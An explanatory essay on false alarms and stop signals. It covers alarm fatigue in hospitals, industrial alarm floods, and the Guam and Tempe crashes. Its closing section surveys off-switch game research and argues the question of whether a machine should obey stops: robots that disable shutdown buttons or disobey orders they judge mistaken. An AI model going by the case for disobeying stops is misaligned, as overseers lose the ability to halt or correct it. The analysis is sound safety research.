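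Low compliance alone doesn't prove a cry-wolf effect. About 40% of residents disobeyed mandatory evacuation orders before Hurricane Ike in 2008, but they may have stayed because they worried about traffic, expense or looting. To isolate the effect of false alarms, researchers would need to compare similar people who had experienced different numbers of them. Mackie (2011), in *Crying Wolf*, reviewed the literature on disaster warnings and found no agreed way to measure "warning fatigue". She also found that some writers called warning fatigue a myth while describing people who had become complacent after repeated warnings.

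Rein and colleagues report that air traffic controllers generally think Conflict Probe gives too many false or unimportant alerts. The FAA therefore feared that putting it on the main radar display would distract them. These opinions don't show that controllers ignore true alerts.

### When ignoring an alarm is right

Ignoring an alarm is a mistake only if acting on it would have been worthwhile. The good monitor's alarms are worth acting on if B is 100 times K, but not if B is 10 times K. In the first case, operators who ignore the alarms have lost trust in them and are doing harm, so retraining makes sense. The operators are right to ignore them in the second case, and the owner should change the threshold or the detector.

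The road-salting experiment contains an example of each. People who were advised to salt when the chance of frost was at least 10% could have saved about $120 a night by always following the advice, so their distrust was expensive. People with the 40% threshold would have lost money by always following the advice, and did better by also using their own judgement. When an alarm has a high threshold, people should comply with it but not rely much on its silence. In this case, the best policy was to salt whenever advised to, because the chance of frost was then at least twice the level at which salting pays. Advice to withhold salt didn't deserve the same trust, since the chance of frost could still be almost 40%.

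People also have to learn an alarm's precision from experience, and a few false alarms are weak evidence of low precision. Suppose Aesop's villagers began by treating every precision from 0 to 100% as equally likely for the boy's alarms. After n false alarms and no true ones, their best estimate of his precision would be 1/(n + 2). Three false alarms would lower it to 20%, still twice the 10% at which responding becomes worthwhile. It would take eight in a row to reach 10%, and if C/L were 1%, it would take 98 to reach that threshold. The villagers in the fable gave up after two or three, which was too soon unless they had other reasons to think that he was lying.

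Lost trust may also be hard to restore. In another of LeClerc's experiments, people who first received inaccurate forecasts did not regain trust when the forecasts improved.

A successful alarm can look like a false one. In the version of the fable that Mackie regards as the original, the boy really saw a wolf each time. The noise of the villagers running to help scared it away before they saw it, so his alarms appeared to have zero precision. The same can happen with any stop signal that prevents the harm it warns of, unless someone shows people afterwards what set it off.

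## Alarm fatigue and disabled warnings in hospitals, plants and vehicles

Hospitals call the cry-wolf effect alarm fatigue. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, reviewed 32 publications on it and found no agreed definition. Their working definition includes sensory overload and emotional strain as well as slower responses. Besides ignoring alarms, people switch them off or build systems that suppress them, and some patients and passengers have died with no alarm sounding.

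### Correct alarms that need no action

A bedside monitor sounds an alarm when a measurement such as heart rate crosses a limit, or when its software detects a dangerous heart rhythm. The alarm is false if the patient was not in the state the monitor reported. For example, brushing one's teeth can shake the electrodes and produce a signal that looks like a lethal rhythm. An alarm can also be correct but need no action, because the change was harmless or ended by itself.

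Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients, of which 381,560 were audible. Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm against the stored recordings and found that 88.8% were false. One patient with weak heart signals produced 45% of the checked alarms. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the rest were too.

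Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, filmed 40 patients at a children's hospital and assessed whether each alarm was correct and whether it needed action. An alarm needed action if it led, or should have led, to treatment or a bedside consultation. The next table combines results from the two studies.

| Alarm | Setting | Number | Correct | Needed action |
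|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | Children's intensive care | 194 | 95% | 1% |
| Blood oxygen | Children's intensive care | 197 | 83% | 39% |
| Blood oxygen | Children's ward | 590 | 24% | 2% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | Adult intensive care | 3,527 | 5% | 0.3% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | Adult intensive care | 4,361 | 5% | 0% |

Ventricular tachycardia is a fast heart rhythm that can kill, but treatment guidelines recommend drugs only if it lasts 30 seconds or more. Twelve of the alarms were for episodes that long. (The row leaves out 334 correct alarms from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode.) The guidelines recommend no treatment for accelerated ventricular rhythm, however long it lasts.

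The heart-rate alarms for children were almost never useful, even though they were almost always right about the heart rate. Under the break-even rule, an alarm about a state that nobody should treat has no benefit B, so it counts as a false stop however accurate it is. Better sensors can't fix this kind of alarm, so the hospital has to change what sets it off.

Some false alarms can be removed with little loss. One of the San Francisco units used an alarm for a change in the heart trace that can mean the heart muscle is short of blood. The change counts as a sign of this only if it lasts at least a minute, but 91% of the 6,196 alarms ended sooner. A one-minute delay would have removed all of those and kept every alarm that met the definition, though each would have sounded a minute later.

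An alarm can be worth keeping even if few of its alerts are useful. Bonafide and colleagues found that 12.9% of all alarms about the patient's condition needed action in intensive care and 1.0% on the ward. Answering every ward alarm is worthwhile if the benefit of a useful one is more than 99 times the harm of a needless one. That is easy to believe if a needless alarm takes a nurse one minute and a useful one sometimes saves a child's life. The alarm is harder to justify if each needless alarm also makes nurses slower to answer the next one.

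### Why the counts differ

Recent reviews agree that most hospital alarms need no action, but their figures vary widely. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues, 2025) reports that less than 23% of intensive care alarms need action. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026) reports that 72% to 99% of alarms needed no action in earlier studies, and that more recent reviews give figures of up to 94%.

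The number of alarms varies even more. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites about 820 per intensive care patient per day, and up to 1,503. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, 2026) gives 150 to 400 a day.

Much of this variation comes from what researchers count. The San Francisco monitors produced 187 audible alarms per occupied bed per day, or about 1,250 including alarms that only displayed a text message. Equipment faults can also account for most alarms. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, counted 396,011 alarms in three Swedish emergency departments over two months. More than 85% were technical alarms, such as those for a loose electrode.

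Alarm counts also depend on how long a monitor's alarm is delayed. In a Kenyan unit for newborn babies, *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* recorded 565,413 alarms, of which 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. A 30-second delay would have produced a far lower count from the same babies. The choice of patients also affects the count, and Bonafide and colleagues first approached nurses whose patients had the most alarms.

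The definition of "needing action" is a less obvious cause. Klopfenstein and colleagues label alarms automatically from hospital records, and count one as actionable if staff responded with a treatment such as more oxygen or a change of drug. Checking the patient doesn't count. Automatic labelling can cover millions of alarms, but an alarm that staff wrongly ignored would count as needing no action. The method could therefore overstate the number of needless alarms in a unit with severe alarm fatigue. Bonafide and colleagues avoided this by having a physician review the recordings and count the alarms that should have led to action.

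None of these figures gives the hit rate H, since they all come from alarms alone.

### Do needless alarms slow nurses down?

Bonafide and colleagues also timed how long nurses took to answer alarms that might signal an emergency and that sounded when no clinician was in the room. They grouped these alarms by the number of needless alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours. The table shows how many minutes passed before nurses had answered half and three-quarters of the alarms in each group.

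| Needless alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care: half | Intensive care: three-quarters | Ward: half | Ward: three-quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 | 8.0 | 9.8 | 17.8 |
| 30–79 | 6.3 | 17.8 | 11.6 | 22.4 |
| 80 or more | 16.0 | 28.4 | 8.3 | 57.6 |

In intensive care, nurses took longer to respond at every level. On the ward, the median response time hardly changed and was slightly lower in the group with the most alarms, but the slowest quarter of responses took more than three times as long.

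This fits alarm fatigue, but other explanations fit too. A nurse who has checked the same child ten times may reasonably expect the eleventh alarm to be harmless too. Nurses whose patients set off more alarms may also be busier. The study had 36 nurses, too few to adjust for such differences. The groups with the most needless alarms contained only 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward.

A later study by the same group did not find the effect. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that the number of needless alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to response time, but the type of alarm did. Nurses answered alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes and other alarms in 10.4. They were also quicker when earlier alarms from the patient had needed action (5.5 minutes against 10.7) and slower when family members were in the room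 (11.7 against 6.3). Nurses with one patient took 3.5 minutes, and those with more than two took 10.6.

These nurses seem to have estimated the chance of danger and gone first to the patients who most needed them. In the San Francisco units, two-thirds of the alarms for ventricular fibrillation, a lethal rhythm, were correct, compared with 3% of those for a slow ventricular rhythm, so a nurse who treats the two alarms differently is using the monitor well. But nurses with at least a year's experience took twice as long to respond as newer ones (8.8 minutes against 4.4), which could reflect better judgement or fatigue.

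The Swedish data support the same conclusion. Staff confirmed half of the most severe alarms within 11 seconds, and an extra 128 alarms per hour added only one second to that. For less severe alarms the median was 132 seconds, and five extra alarms per hour added a second. But confirming an alarm only means pressing a button at the monitor, so these times don't show whether anyone assessed the patient.

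Most research on alarm fatigue doesn't measure how staff respond to alarms. Michels and colleagues found that questionnaires were the most common method. Questionnaires can show that nurses feel overwhelmed, which is a harm in itself, but they can't show that nurses miss emergencies.

### How strong is the evidence of harm?

Alarm failures kill patients. *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* (Shah and Senapati, 2026) cites 98 serious alarm-related events, 80 of them fatal, that the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, recorded from 2009 to 2012. It also cites a US Food and Drug Administration figure of 566 alarm-related deaths between 2005 and 2010.

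In 2010, a hospital patient's monitor sounded several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped. Nobody working on the unit recalled hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

These records can't show how often alarm fatigue kills. Hospitals don't report every event, and the true number may be up to ten times higher, according to *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2025). Some events counted as "alarm-related" also have causes other than fatigue. Shah and Senapati cite an analysis of monitoring incidents in which about 47% of events were human errors, such as flat batteries, wrongly connected leads and poor communication. The records also leave out patients whom alarms saved.

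Researchers have not shown that reducing alarms saves lives. Ferreira and colleagues reviewed nine studies and found that the studies rarely measured what happened to patients. In one study, adjusting heart and breathing alarm limits by about 15% cut needless alarms by up to 43%. In another, alarms increased after staff tailored the limits to each patient. The review also cites a pooled analysis in which programmes to reduce alarms had only a small overall effect on the number of alarms.

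*Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (Ong, Vidanes and colleagues, 2026) found little direct evidence that improvements last or that staff watch patients better afterwards. An earlier pilot, *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* (Sowan, Gomez and colleagues, 2016), found that new default settings and ordinary training weren't enough to reduce alarm fatigue in an intensive care unit.

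### A trial of removing alarms

The best test of removing an alarm involves those meant to prevent falls. Many hospitals use pressure pads that sound when a patient at risk of falling gets out of a bed or chair. *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* (Pu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which 52% of these alarms were false and a nurse who wasn't already in the room took 65 seconds on average to arrive. An unsteady patient may fall well before then.

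Pu and colleagues ran a randomised trial on 18 hospital wards in Melbourne over ten months. All began with their usual alarms. Pairs of wards then switched, at randomly chosen times, to fewer alarms or to none unless a nurse judged one essential.

Before the trial, a committee of managers and clinicians voted on how many falls the alarms would have to prevent to justify their cost, the staff time and the disturbance to patients. They chose 2 falls per 1,000 occupied bed days. Few alarm owners state such a break-even point in advance.

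| Change | Estimated extra falls per 1,000 bed days | 95% interval | One-sided upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer alarms | 0.22 | −1.89 to 2.34 | 2.00 |
| No alarms | 0.90 | −2.41 to 4.21 | 3.68 |

The trial judged each change by the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the increase in falls. Using fewer alarms narrowly passed, with a limit just below the threshold of 2. Removing the alarms did not pass, although the trial didn't show that removal causes falls. Patients on wards without alarms reported less disturbed sleep.

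The result for fewer alarms is weaker than it sounds. On those wards, the share of patients with an alarm fell by only 7.6 percentage points, or about 76 of every 1,000 bed days. The limit for an acceptable increase was 2 falls per 1,000 bed days, which is large because it would mean one extra fall for every 38 days on which an alarm was removed. The wards also didn't follow their instructions closely. Wards assigned to use no alarms did so in 29 of 45 monthly measurements, and wards assigned to use fewer alarms placed patients more often where staff could see them from outside the room. A hospital could reasonably cut back on bed alarms after this trial, but it has no evidence that the same is true of heart monitors.

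### Alarm floods

In an industrial control room, the worst problem is often an alarm flood, in which one fault sets off hundreds of alarms within minutes. The standard example is the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on July 24, 1994.

A storm disturbed the plant, and a valve closed, trapping liquid in part of the process. The operators tried to reopen the valve, and the control system showed it as open when it was still shut. They eventually tried to send the excess to the flare, a tall chimney that burns off unwanted gas. Process Engineering's *Luck helped mitigate Texaco fire* describes how the flare system became overloaded and a corroded pipe gave way, releasing about 20 tonnes of liquid and vapour, which exploded. Few people were on the site because it was a Sunday, but 26 were injured, and rebuilding cost about £48 million.

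In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Suppose that an operator needs a minute to read an alarm, work out its cause and respond. The two of them had 22 minutes of working time between them, enough for 22 alarms. If they had picked alarms at random, any particular one would have had an 8% chance of an answer. A signal's effective hit rate is

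H × share of alarms answered in time

so even an alarm that detected the danger perfectly would have had an effective hit rate of 8%. Operators don't pick at random, of course, and good priorities can direct them to the alarms that matter. At Milford Haven the priorities were poor.

The alarms were only one cause. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, investigated the accident, and its report, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, also lists inadequate maintenance, a change to the plant whose consequences nobody had assessed, and control screens that gave no overview of the process. The operators kept trying to run the unit when they should have shut it down. Fewer alarms would have given them more time to realise this, but the pipe would still have needed repair.

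Industry guidance now sets limits on alarm rates. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* gives the limits in EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of equipment users: an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation, and fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset. The American standard ISA-18.2 has similar benchmarks for each operator. About one alarm in ten minutes is acceptable, two are the most a person can manage for long, and more than ten count as a flood. Milford Haven's rate was about 25 times the EEMUA limit for an upset.

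One alarm every ten minutes is 144 a day. A nurse looking after two average patients in the San Francisco units would have heard 374 alarms in 24 hours, about two and a half times as many. The comparison is rough because a nurse at the bedside can dismiss some alarms at a glance.

A plant can exceed these limits for years without an alarm flood. In September 1998, explosions at an Australian gas plant killed two people, injured eight and cut off most of Melbourne's gas for two weeks. According to *Alarm handling*, a briefing from the oil and gas industry group HPOG, operators there routinely ignored alarms, which came 300 to 400 times a day. During one incident they received 8,500, about 12 a minute.

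Rate limits help spot trouble, but a plant can meet them by deleting the wrong alarms. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* sets a better test, which is that each alarm should have a defined response and sound early enough for the operator to carry it out. An alarm that fails this test takes up attention without any benefit. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Milford Haven incident summary* draws similar lessons from the refinery, which needed fewer alarms overall and more emphasis on a few of them. It also recommends adding a critical alarm for high liquid levels in the drums that protect a flare.

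Even a well-designed alarm can be credited with only a limited reduction in risk when it depends on a person to respond. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* describes a basic safety alarm, together with the operator's response, as reducing risk by a factor of up to 10. For a tenfold reduction, the alarm and the operator together must prevent at least nine in ten accidents. If the alarm sounds in 95% of dangerous cases, the operator must respond correctly and in time in about 95% of those.

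### From nuisance to bypass

People who can't get an alarm fixed tend to find ways around it. They typically start by silencing individual alarms, then widen the limits so that the alarm sounds less often, and finally switch it off. Each workaround saves time immediately, and most days nothing goes wrong, but when the event the alarm was meant to catch does occur, nobody is warned.

Hospital staff commonly silence alarms. Bråberg and colleagues cite a study in which 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. Drew and colleagues note that staff sometimes silence an alarm at the central station without checking the patient.

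Widening an alarm limit raises the threshold for a warning, which can be the right decision. One San Francisco patient had a persistent irregular heartbeat of 130 to 135 beats per minute, just above the alarm limit of 130. Nobody adjusted the settings, and the monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. Raising the limit to 150 would have removed many of them. But Shah and Senapati warn that limits can become so loose that the monitor misses real deterioration, and a limit that suits one patient may be dangerous for another.

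Switching off an alarm reduces its hit rate to zero. A nurse told Zhu and colleagues that some coworkers turned off blood-pressure monitoring so the machine would stay quiet no matter how far the pressure fell. Bråberg and colleagues describe a case in which staff turned off a patient's alarms after surgery and never turned them back on. The patient had trouble breathing, which nobody noticed, and died.

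A disabled alarm is more dangerous than a missing one if people don't know it is off, because they may keep relying on it and take its silence to mean that nothing is wrong. Machines can also disable their own alarms. During prolonged electrical noise, the San Francisco monitors stopped detecting all abnormal heart rhythms, including lethal ones. They signaled this with a technical alarm, the kind staff hear most often and have most reason to ignore.

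### Guam, 1997

The person who disables an alarm may be far from those who need it. On August 6, 1997, Korean Air Flight 801, a Boeing 747, flew into a hill while approaching Guam's airport at night, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. Air traffic controllers there had a minimum safe altitude warning system, which compares an aircraft's height with the terrain and alerts the controller if it is too low, so that the controller can warn the crew.

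The Federal Aviation Administration had disabled the system within 54 nautical miles of the radar because it produced too many nuisance alerts. That area included the whole approach to the airport. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, concluded in its 2000 report that a working system would have alerted controllers about a minute before the crash.

The NTSB mainly blamed the crew. It found that the captain had failed to brief and fly the approach properly, and that the first officer and flight engineer had failed to check what he was doing. The captain's fatigue and the airline's inadequate training contributed to these failures. The radio beam that normally guides aircraft down at the correct angle was out of service, so the crew had to manage the descent in steps. The NTSB listed the FAA's decision to inhibit the warning and its poor management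 of the warning system as contributing factors.

Even with the system on, a controller would have had to notice the alert and warn the crew, and the crew would have had to climb, all within that minute. The warning might have failed, but it was a separate check that didn't depend on the crew's understanding of where they were, and the FAA had removed it almost everywhere it could have been useful. Changing the alert area to fit the normal descent path would have reduced nuisance alerts while still warning of an aircraft far below that path.

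### Tempe, 2018

Designers can bypass a stop signal before anyone uses it. On March 18, 2018, a test car controlled by Uber's automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, each time discarding her earlier movements when predicting her path. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it calculated that a collision was imminent, then waited one second.

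Uber had built in this one-second delay, called action suppression, because false detections could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. During that second, the system was meant to check the hazard or find another path, or the operator could take over. The system sounded an alert and began to slow the car only after the second had passed, 0.2 seconds before impact. At 40 miles per hour, a car travels about 18 metres in one second.

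The fear of false stops was reasonable, since a car that brakes hard when the road ahead is clear may be hit from behind. But the one-second delay also applied to true detections, and it took up most of the time available in an emergency. Uber had also disabled the car manufacturer's own emergency braking while its system was driving, so that the two would not interfere with each other. That left the human operator as the only safeguard during the delay, and nothing alerted her when it began.

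She was looking at her phone, which the NTSB found had distracted her throughout the trip. The agency gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks inadequately, supervising its operators poorly and failing to guard against their growing complacency, and attributed all three failures to a weak safety culture. The other factors it cited were the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated-vehicle testing. Uber removed the delay after the crash.

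Complacency, or misplaced reliance, meant that the designers couldn't assume a person would respond within a second. They had reduced the false-stop rate by leaving real emergencies to someone who was unlikely to respond in time.

### Warning signs to track

Most of these problems show up in an alarm system's records before an accident happens. Shah and Senapati argue that hospitals which don't audit response times tend to discover weaknesses only after a serious event.

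The override share is the proportion of alarms that people dismiss without acting. It is easy to measure, but it doesn't show whether people dismissed the right alarms. On the children's ward, where 1% of alarms needed action, nurses who always made the right choice would have an override share of 99%. So would nurses who answered a random 1% of alarms and missed nearly every emergency. Telling the two apart requires reviewing a random sample of the overridden alarms, and a large one if few alarms need action. Even without a review, a sudden rise in the share means that either the alarms or the people have changed.

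The owner should track the time within which staff answer 90% or 95% of alarms of each type, as well as the average response time. In the ward results above, the median fell slightly while the slowest responses became much slower, and the slow responses are the ones that harm patients in danger. Timing should stop when someone looks at the patient or the plant, because staff can silence an alarm without checking either.

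A list of muted and bypassed alarms should give the person responsible, the reason and an expiry date for each. The expiry date is needed because a bypass can stay in place after the reason for it has passed, as with the patient whose alarms stayed off after surgery. The list should also include software settings that delay or limit a stop, such as Uber's one-second wait, and the people who rely on the alarms should be able to see it. Anyone reading a count of alarms should also check this list, because the count falls when alarms are switched off as well as when they are fixed.

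The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) covers two alarm measures for industrial plants. One is the number of critical alarms per operator hour, which relates alarms to the people available to answer them. The other is the number of standing alarms, which stay on so long that operators stop noticing them.

Repeated alarms from one source are usually the easiest to fix. In the hospital study, 1,430 of the 5,070 alarms came from one child within five hours. In San Francisco, only a third of patients with pacemakers had the monitor's pacemaker setting switched on, and without it the monitor could mistake a paced heartbeat for an abnormal rhythm. A daily list of the ten patients or sensors with the most alarms would help staff find loose electrodes, wrong settings and unsuitable limits, which they could correct without changing alarms elsewhere.

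## When the machine can choose whether to obey

Hospital staff and plant operators work around alarms that get in their way, and a capable AI agent may be able to do the same to a stop signal. Almost any goal gives an agent some incentive to keep running, even if it has no survival instinct. A robot told to fetch coffee, for example, can't fetch it once someone has switched it off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when a robot that could disable its off switch would do better to leave it alone.

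### The off-switch game

In the game, a robot is considering an action whose value to a human is U. The robot's only aim is to maximise that value, but the human knows U and the robot doesn't. The robot has three choices:

- It can act at once, bypassing the human, which yields U.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either allows it, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.
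- It can switch itself off, which also yields 0.

The robot's incentive to wait is the average value of waiting minus that of the better alternative:

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here E means the average over the robot's beliefs about U, and π(U) is the chance that the human allows an action worth U.

If the human never errs, a robot that waits will take every good action and no bad ones. Δ then can't be negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if it is nearly sure the action is good. This is Good's theorem about free information again, with the human's decision as the information.

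The result changes if the human can be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt that it should drive there safely, and the toddler is unlikely to know whether anything is wrong, so showing the toddler a big off switch would be irresponsible. In the extreme case, a robot that is certain of U learns nothing by waiting and can only lose from the human's mistakes.

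When the robot's beliefs about U form a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the incentive becomes

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π′(U) is how steeply the chance of approval rises with the value of the action, and Pr(C) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains by waiting because people are more likely to stop bad actions than good ones. The second is what it would lose by waiting if the human overruled it at random.

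### A two-outcome example

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the bell curve and give the human separate accuracies for good and bad actions. In the notation used here, these are 1 − F and H. Suppose an action is worth +1 with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1. Then the average values are

acting: 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4

waiting: 0.9 × (1 − F) − 0.5 × (1 − H)

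Waiting is better when 0.5H exceeds 0.9F, which means H/F must be more than 1.8. This is the break-even rule with p = 0.1, B = 5 and K = 1, but the robot applies it instead of the owner. The last column of the table shows what happens if the robot wrongly estimates the danger at 1%.

| Human's H | Human's F | H/F | Real gain from waiting | Gain the robot expects at 1% danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
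| 1 | 0 | No limit | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 0.43 | −0.002 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.08 | −0.26 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | −0.06 | −0.37 |

A robot with the right estimate waits for the first three humans and bypasses the fourth. If it instead estimates the chance of danger at 1%, the required ratio rises to 19.8, and the robot bypasses everyone except the human who never errs. It would bypass even someone who catches 95% of dangers and wrongly stops 5% of good actions, although waiting for that person would raise the average value from 0.4 to 0.83.

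A robot that overestimates the danger becomes useless. If it puts the danger at 50%, it calculates that acting is worth −2 and waiting for the third human is worth −0.4, so it switches itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore warn designers against making a robot as uncertain as possible. In their simulations, extra uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to wait, but past a certain point it reduced the value the robot produced. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

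### Two views of deference

Conditional deference is the view that a machine should accept a stop only when the signal is reliable enough to be worth obeying. Its basic model is the off-switch game. Unconditional deference is the view that a machine should accept every legitimate stop, meaning one from a person or system with the authority to give it, no matter how reliable the machine thinks the signal is.

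Under both views, the car may ignore the toddler, either because the toddler is too unreliable (the first view) or because the toddler has no authority over the car (the second), so the example doesn't settle which view is right. The views conflict when an authorised operator orders a stop that the machine calculates to be a mistake. In effect, they differ over whether the machine or its owner should do the break-even calculation.

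The argument for letting a machine disobey is that obeying mistaken orders wastes value. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, compare a robot that follows every order with one that uses past orders to infer what the human wants and then acts on its best estimate. If its model of the human is correct, the second robot never does worse on average, and it does better when the human sometimes errs, but only by disobeying. A more error-prone human makes the eventual advantage larger, but the robot takes longer to reach it because bad orders are poor evidence of what the human wants.

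These robots receive orders of every kind, so the comparison overstates what a machine loses by obeying only stop orders. A machine can halt whenever an authorised person tells it to and still use its own judgement about everything else. The loss is then FK on each harmless action, minus whatever the correct stops save. For the fourth human in the table, that is 0.06 per action.

Milli and colleagues also find that the advantage can reverse when the robot's model is wrong. A robot whose model left out some features the human cared about obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than one that obeyed every order. Extra, irrelevant features made a robot more obedient and did no lasting harm. They advise aiming eventually for robots that judge which orders to follow, but making them err on the side of obedience in the meantime.

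### When the error is in the machine

The main argument for unconditional deference is that people install a stop in case the machine misjudges what is dangerous. A machine that makes this mistake will also underestimate p, so it will require the signal to be most reliable just when it most needs stopping. The robot that put the danger at 1% could not have detected from its own calculation that the figure should have been 10%.

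Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows how much harm this can do. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general theory behind the off-switch game. In Carey's example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows which, and the robot learns about it from the human's instructions. But one robot in ten has a sign error in its code, so it values the −50 outcome at +54 and takes the risky action whatever the human says. In 5% of all cases, the robot has this error and the risky action is worth −50, which lowers the average value by 2.5. The other 95% can add at most 1.9, so nobody should use such a robot.

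Carey then adds a shutdown button and tries several designs.

| Design | Faulty robot | Best average result for the human |
|---|---|---|
| Robot decides whether to obey the button | Ignores it | Negative |
| Button always works | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| Button always works, but the robot can avoid situations where it is available | Avoids them | Negative |
| Same, with a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does a sound robot | 0 |
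| Same, with a reward equal to what shutting down forgoes, and a small cost of avoiding the button | Shuts down | Positive |
| Same, but with a small benefit from avoiding the button | Avoids it | Negative |

The first two rows are the strongest evidence against leaving the decision to the machine. The same faulty robot goes from not worth having to worth 0.9 per use once it can't overrule the button. This shows that a fault can remove all incentive to obey, however much evidence the human provides, though the numbers are invented and so don't show how often such faults occur.

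Defenders of conditional deference have two replies. One is to make the machine represent its own uncertainty properly. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, by Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), a human tells a robot which option is better in each of 30 pairs, making some mistakes. The robot estimates the human's preferences from these answers and decides whether to act, wait or do nothing. In 1,000 simulations, a robot that used only its single best estimate never waited, while robots that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. The first result follows from the theory, since a robot with no doubts expects no benefit from asking, only a risk of human error. If asking carries any penalty, such a robot won't wait even for a perfect human.

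Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers should avoid models that don't measure uncertainty. When people make mistakes, a machine must be uncertain to wait for their decision, but uncertainty doesn't guarantee that it will wait, as the table with the 1% estimate shows. Their robot also starts with correct assumptions about the range of human preferences, which they say is unlikely in practice. Carey's faulty robot is also uncertain about what the human wants, but its uncertainty doesn't extend to the line of code that is wrong. A designer can't easily make a machine uncertain about everything that might matter.

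The other reply is to test the robot's model before trusting it. Milli and colleagues have the robot obey the first ten orders while it checks whether its own model would have led to the same actions. If the model would often have led to different ones, the robot keeps obeying. In simulations, this helped robots whose models left out relevant features and did not hurt the others in the long run. Carey's counterexample is a robot that can't tell a good action from a bad one and records both under the same name. It predicts every order perfectly, passes the test and then chooses the bad action every time. If the good action was shutting down, the robot would ignore shutdown orders permanently.

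Formal guarantees also need strong assumptions about the human. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL-type robot will respect shutdown requests under four conditions. One is that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown (F = 0), which no stop signal in this field achieves.

Bypassing the fourth human in the table, a poor operator, gains 0.06 per action, and bypassing the second, a good one, loses 0.43. By a rough calculation, a machine that sometimes bypasses each of them comes out ahead only if it can tell them apart well enough to bypass the poor operator more than seven times for every time it bypasses the good one. The required ratio would be higher if the loss from a missed danger could exceed 5.

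### What unconditional deference costs

A machine that accepts every legitimate stop leaves its owner with the losses from bad ones. If the operator's ratio is 1.5 and the break-even ratio is 1.8, obeying loses value until the owner retrains the operator or removes the stop. An attacker who gains an operator's authority can also halt useful work at will. Some machines can't safely freeze on the spot, as the falling humanoid robots showed, so the designer has to decide in advance what a safe halt is.

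It is also hard to build. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call a system corrigible if it goes along with its makers' attempts to correct it, even though a rational agent would normally have reasons to resist. They want such a system to:

- shut down when someone presses the button
- have no incentive to prevent the press
- have no incentive to cause it
- pass the same behaviour on to any new systems it creates.

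Thornley adds that the machine should otherwise pursue its goals competently, which rules out a machine that is safe only because it never does anything. Soares and colleagues found that no existing proposal met all their requirements. Carey's table shows why patches fail. A reward for shutting down that is too large makes the robot seek shutdown, and a tiny benefit from avoiding the button can undo a reward that exactly balances what the robot loses by shutting down.

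Carey suggests a small, simple shutdown module whose code engineers could verify, and which would work even if the rest of the system contained serious errors. The machine would also need a slight incentive to keep the module. This is a binding stop, in the sense used earlier, that the machine also can't or won't remove. The owner then has to trust only the module and the machine's incentives to leave it alone, rather than the machine's whole model of the world.

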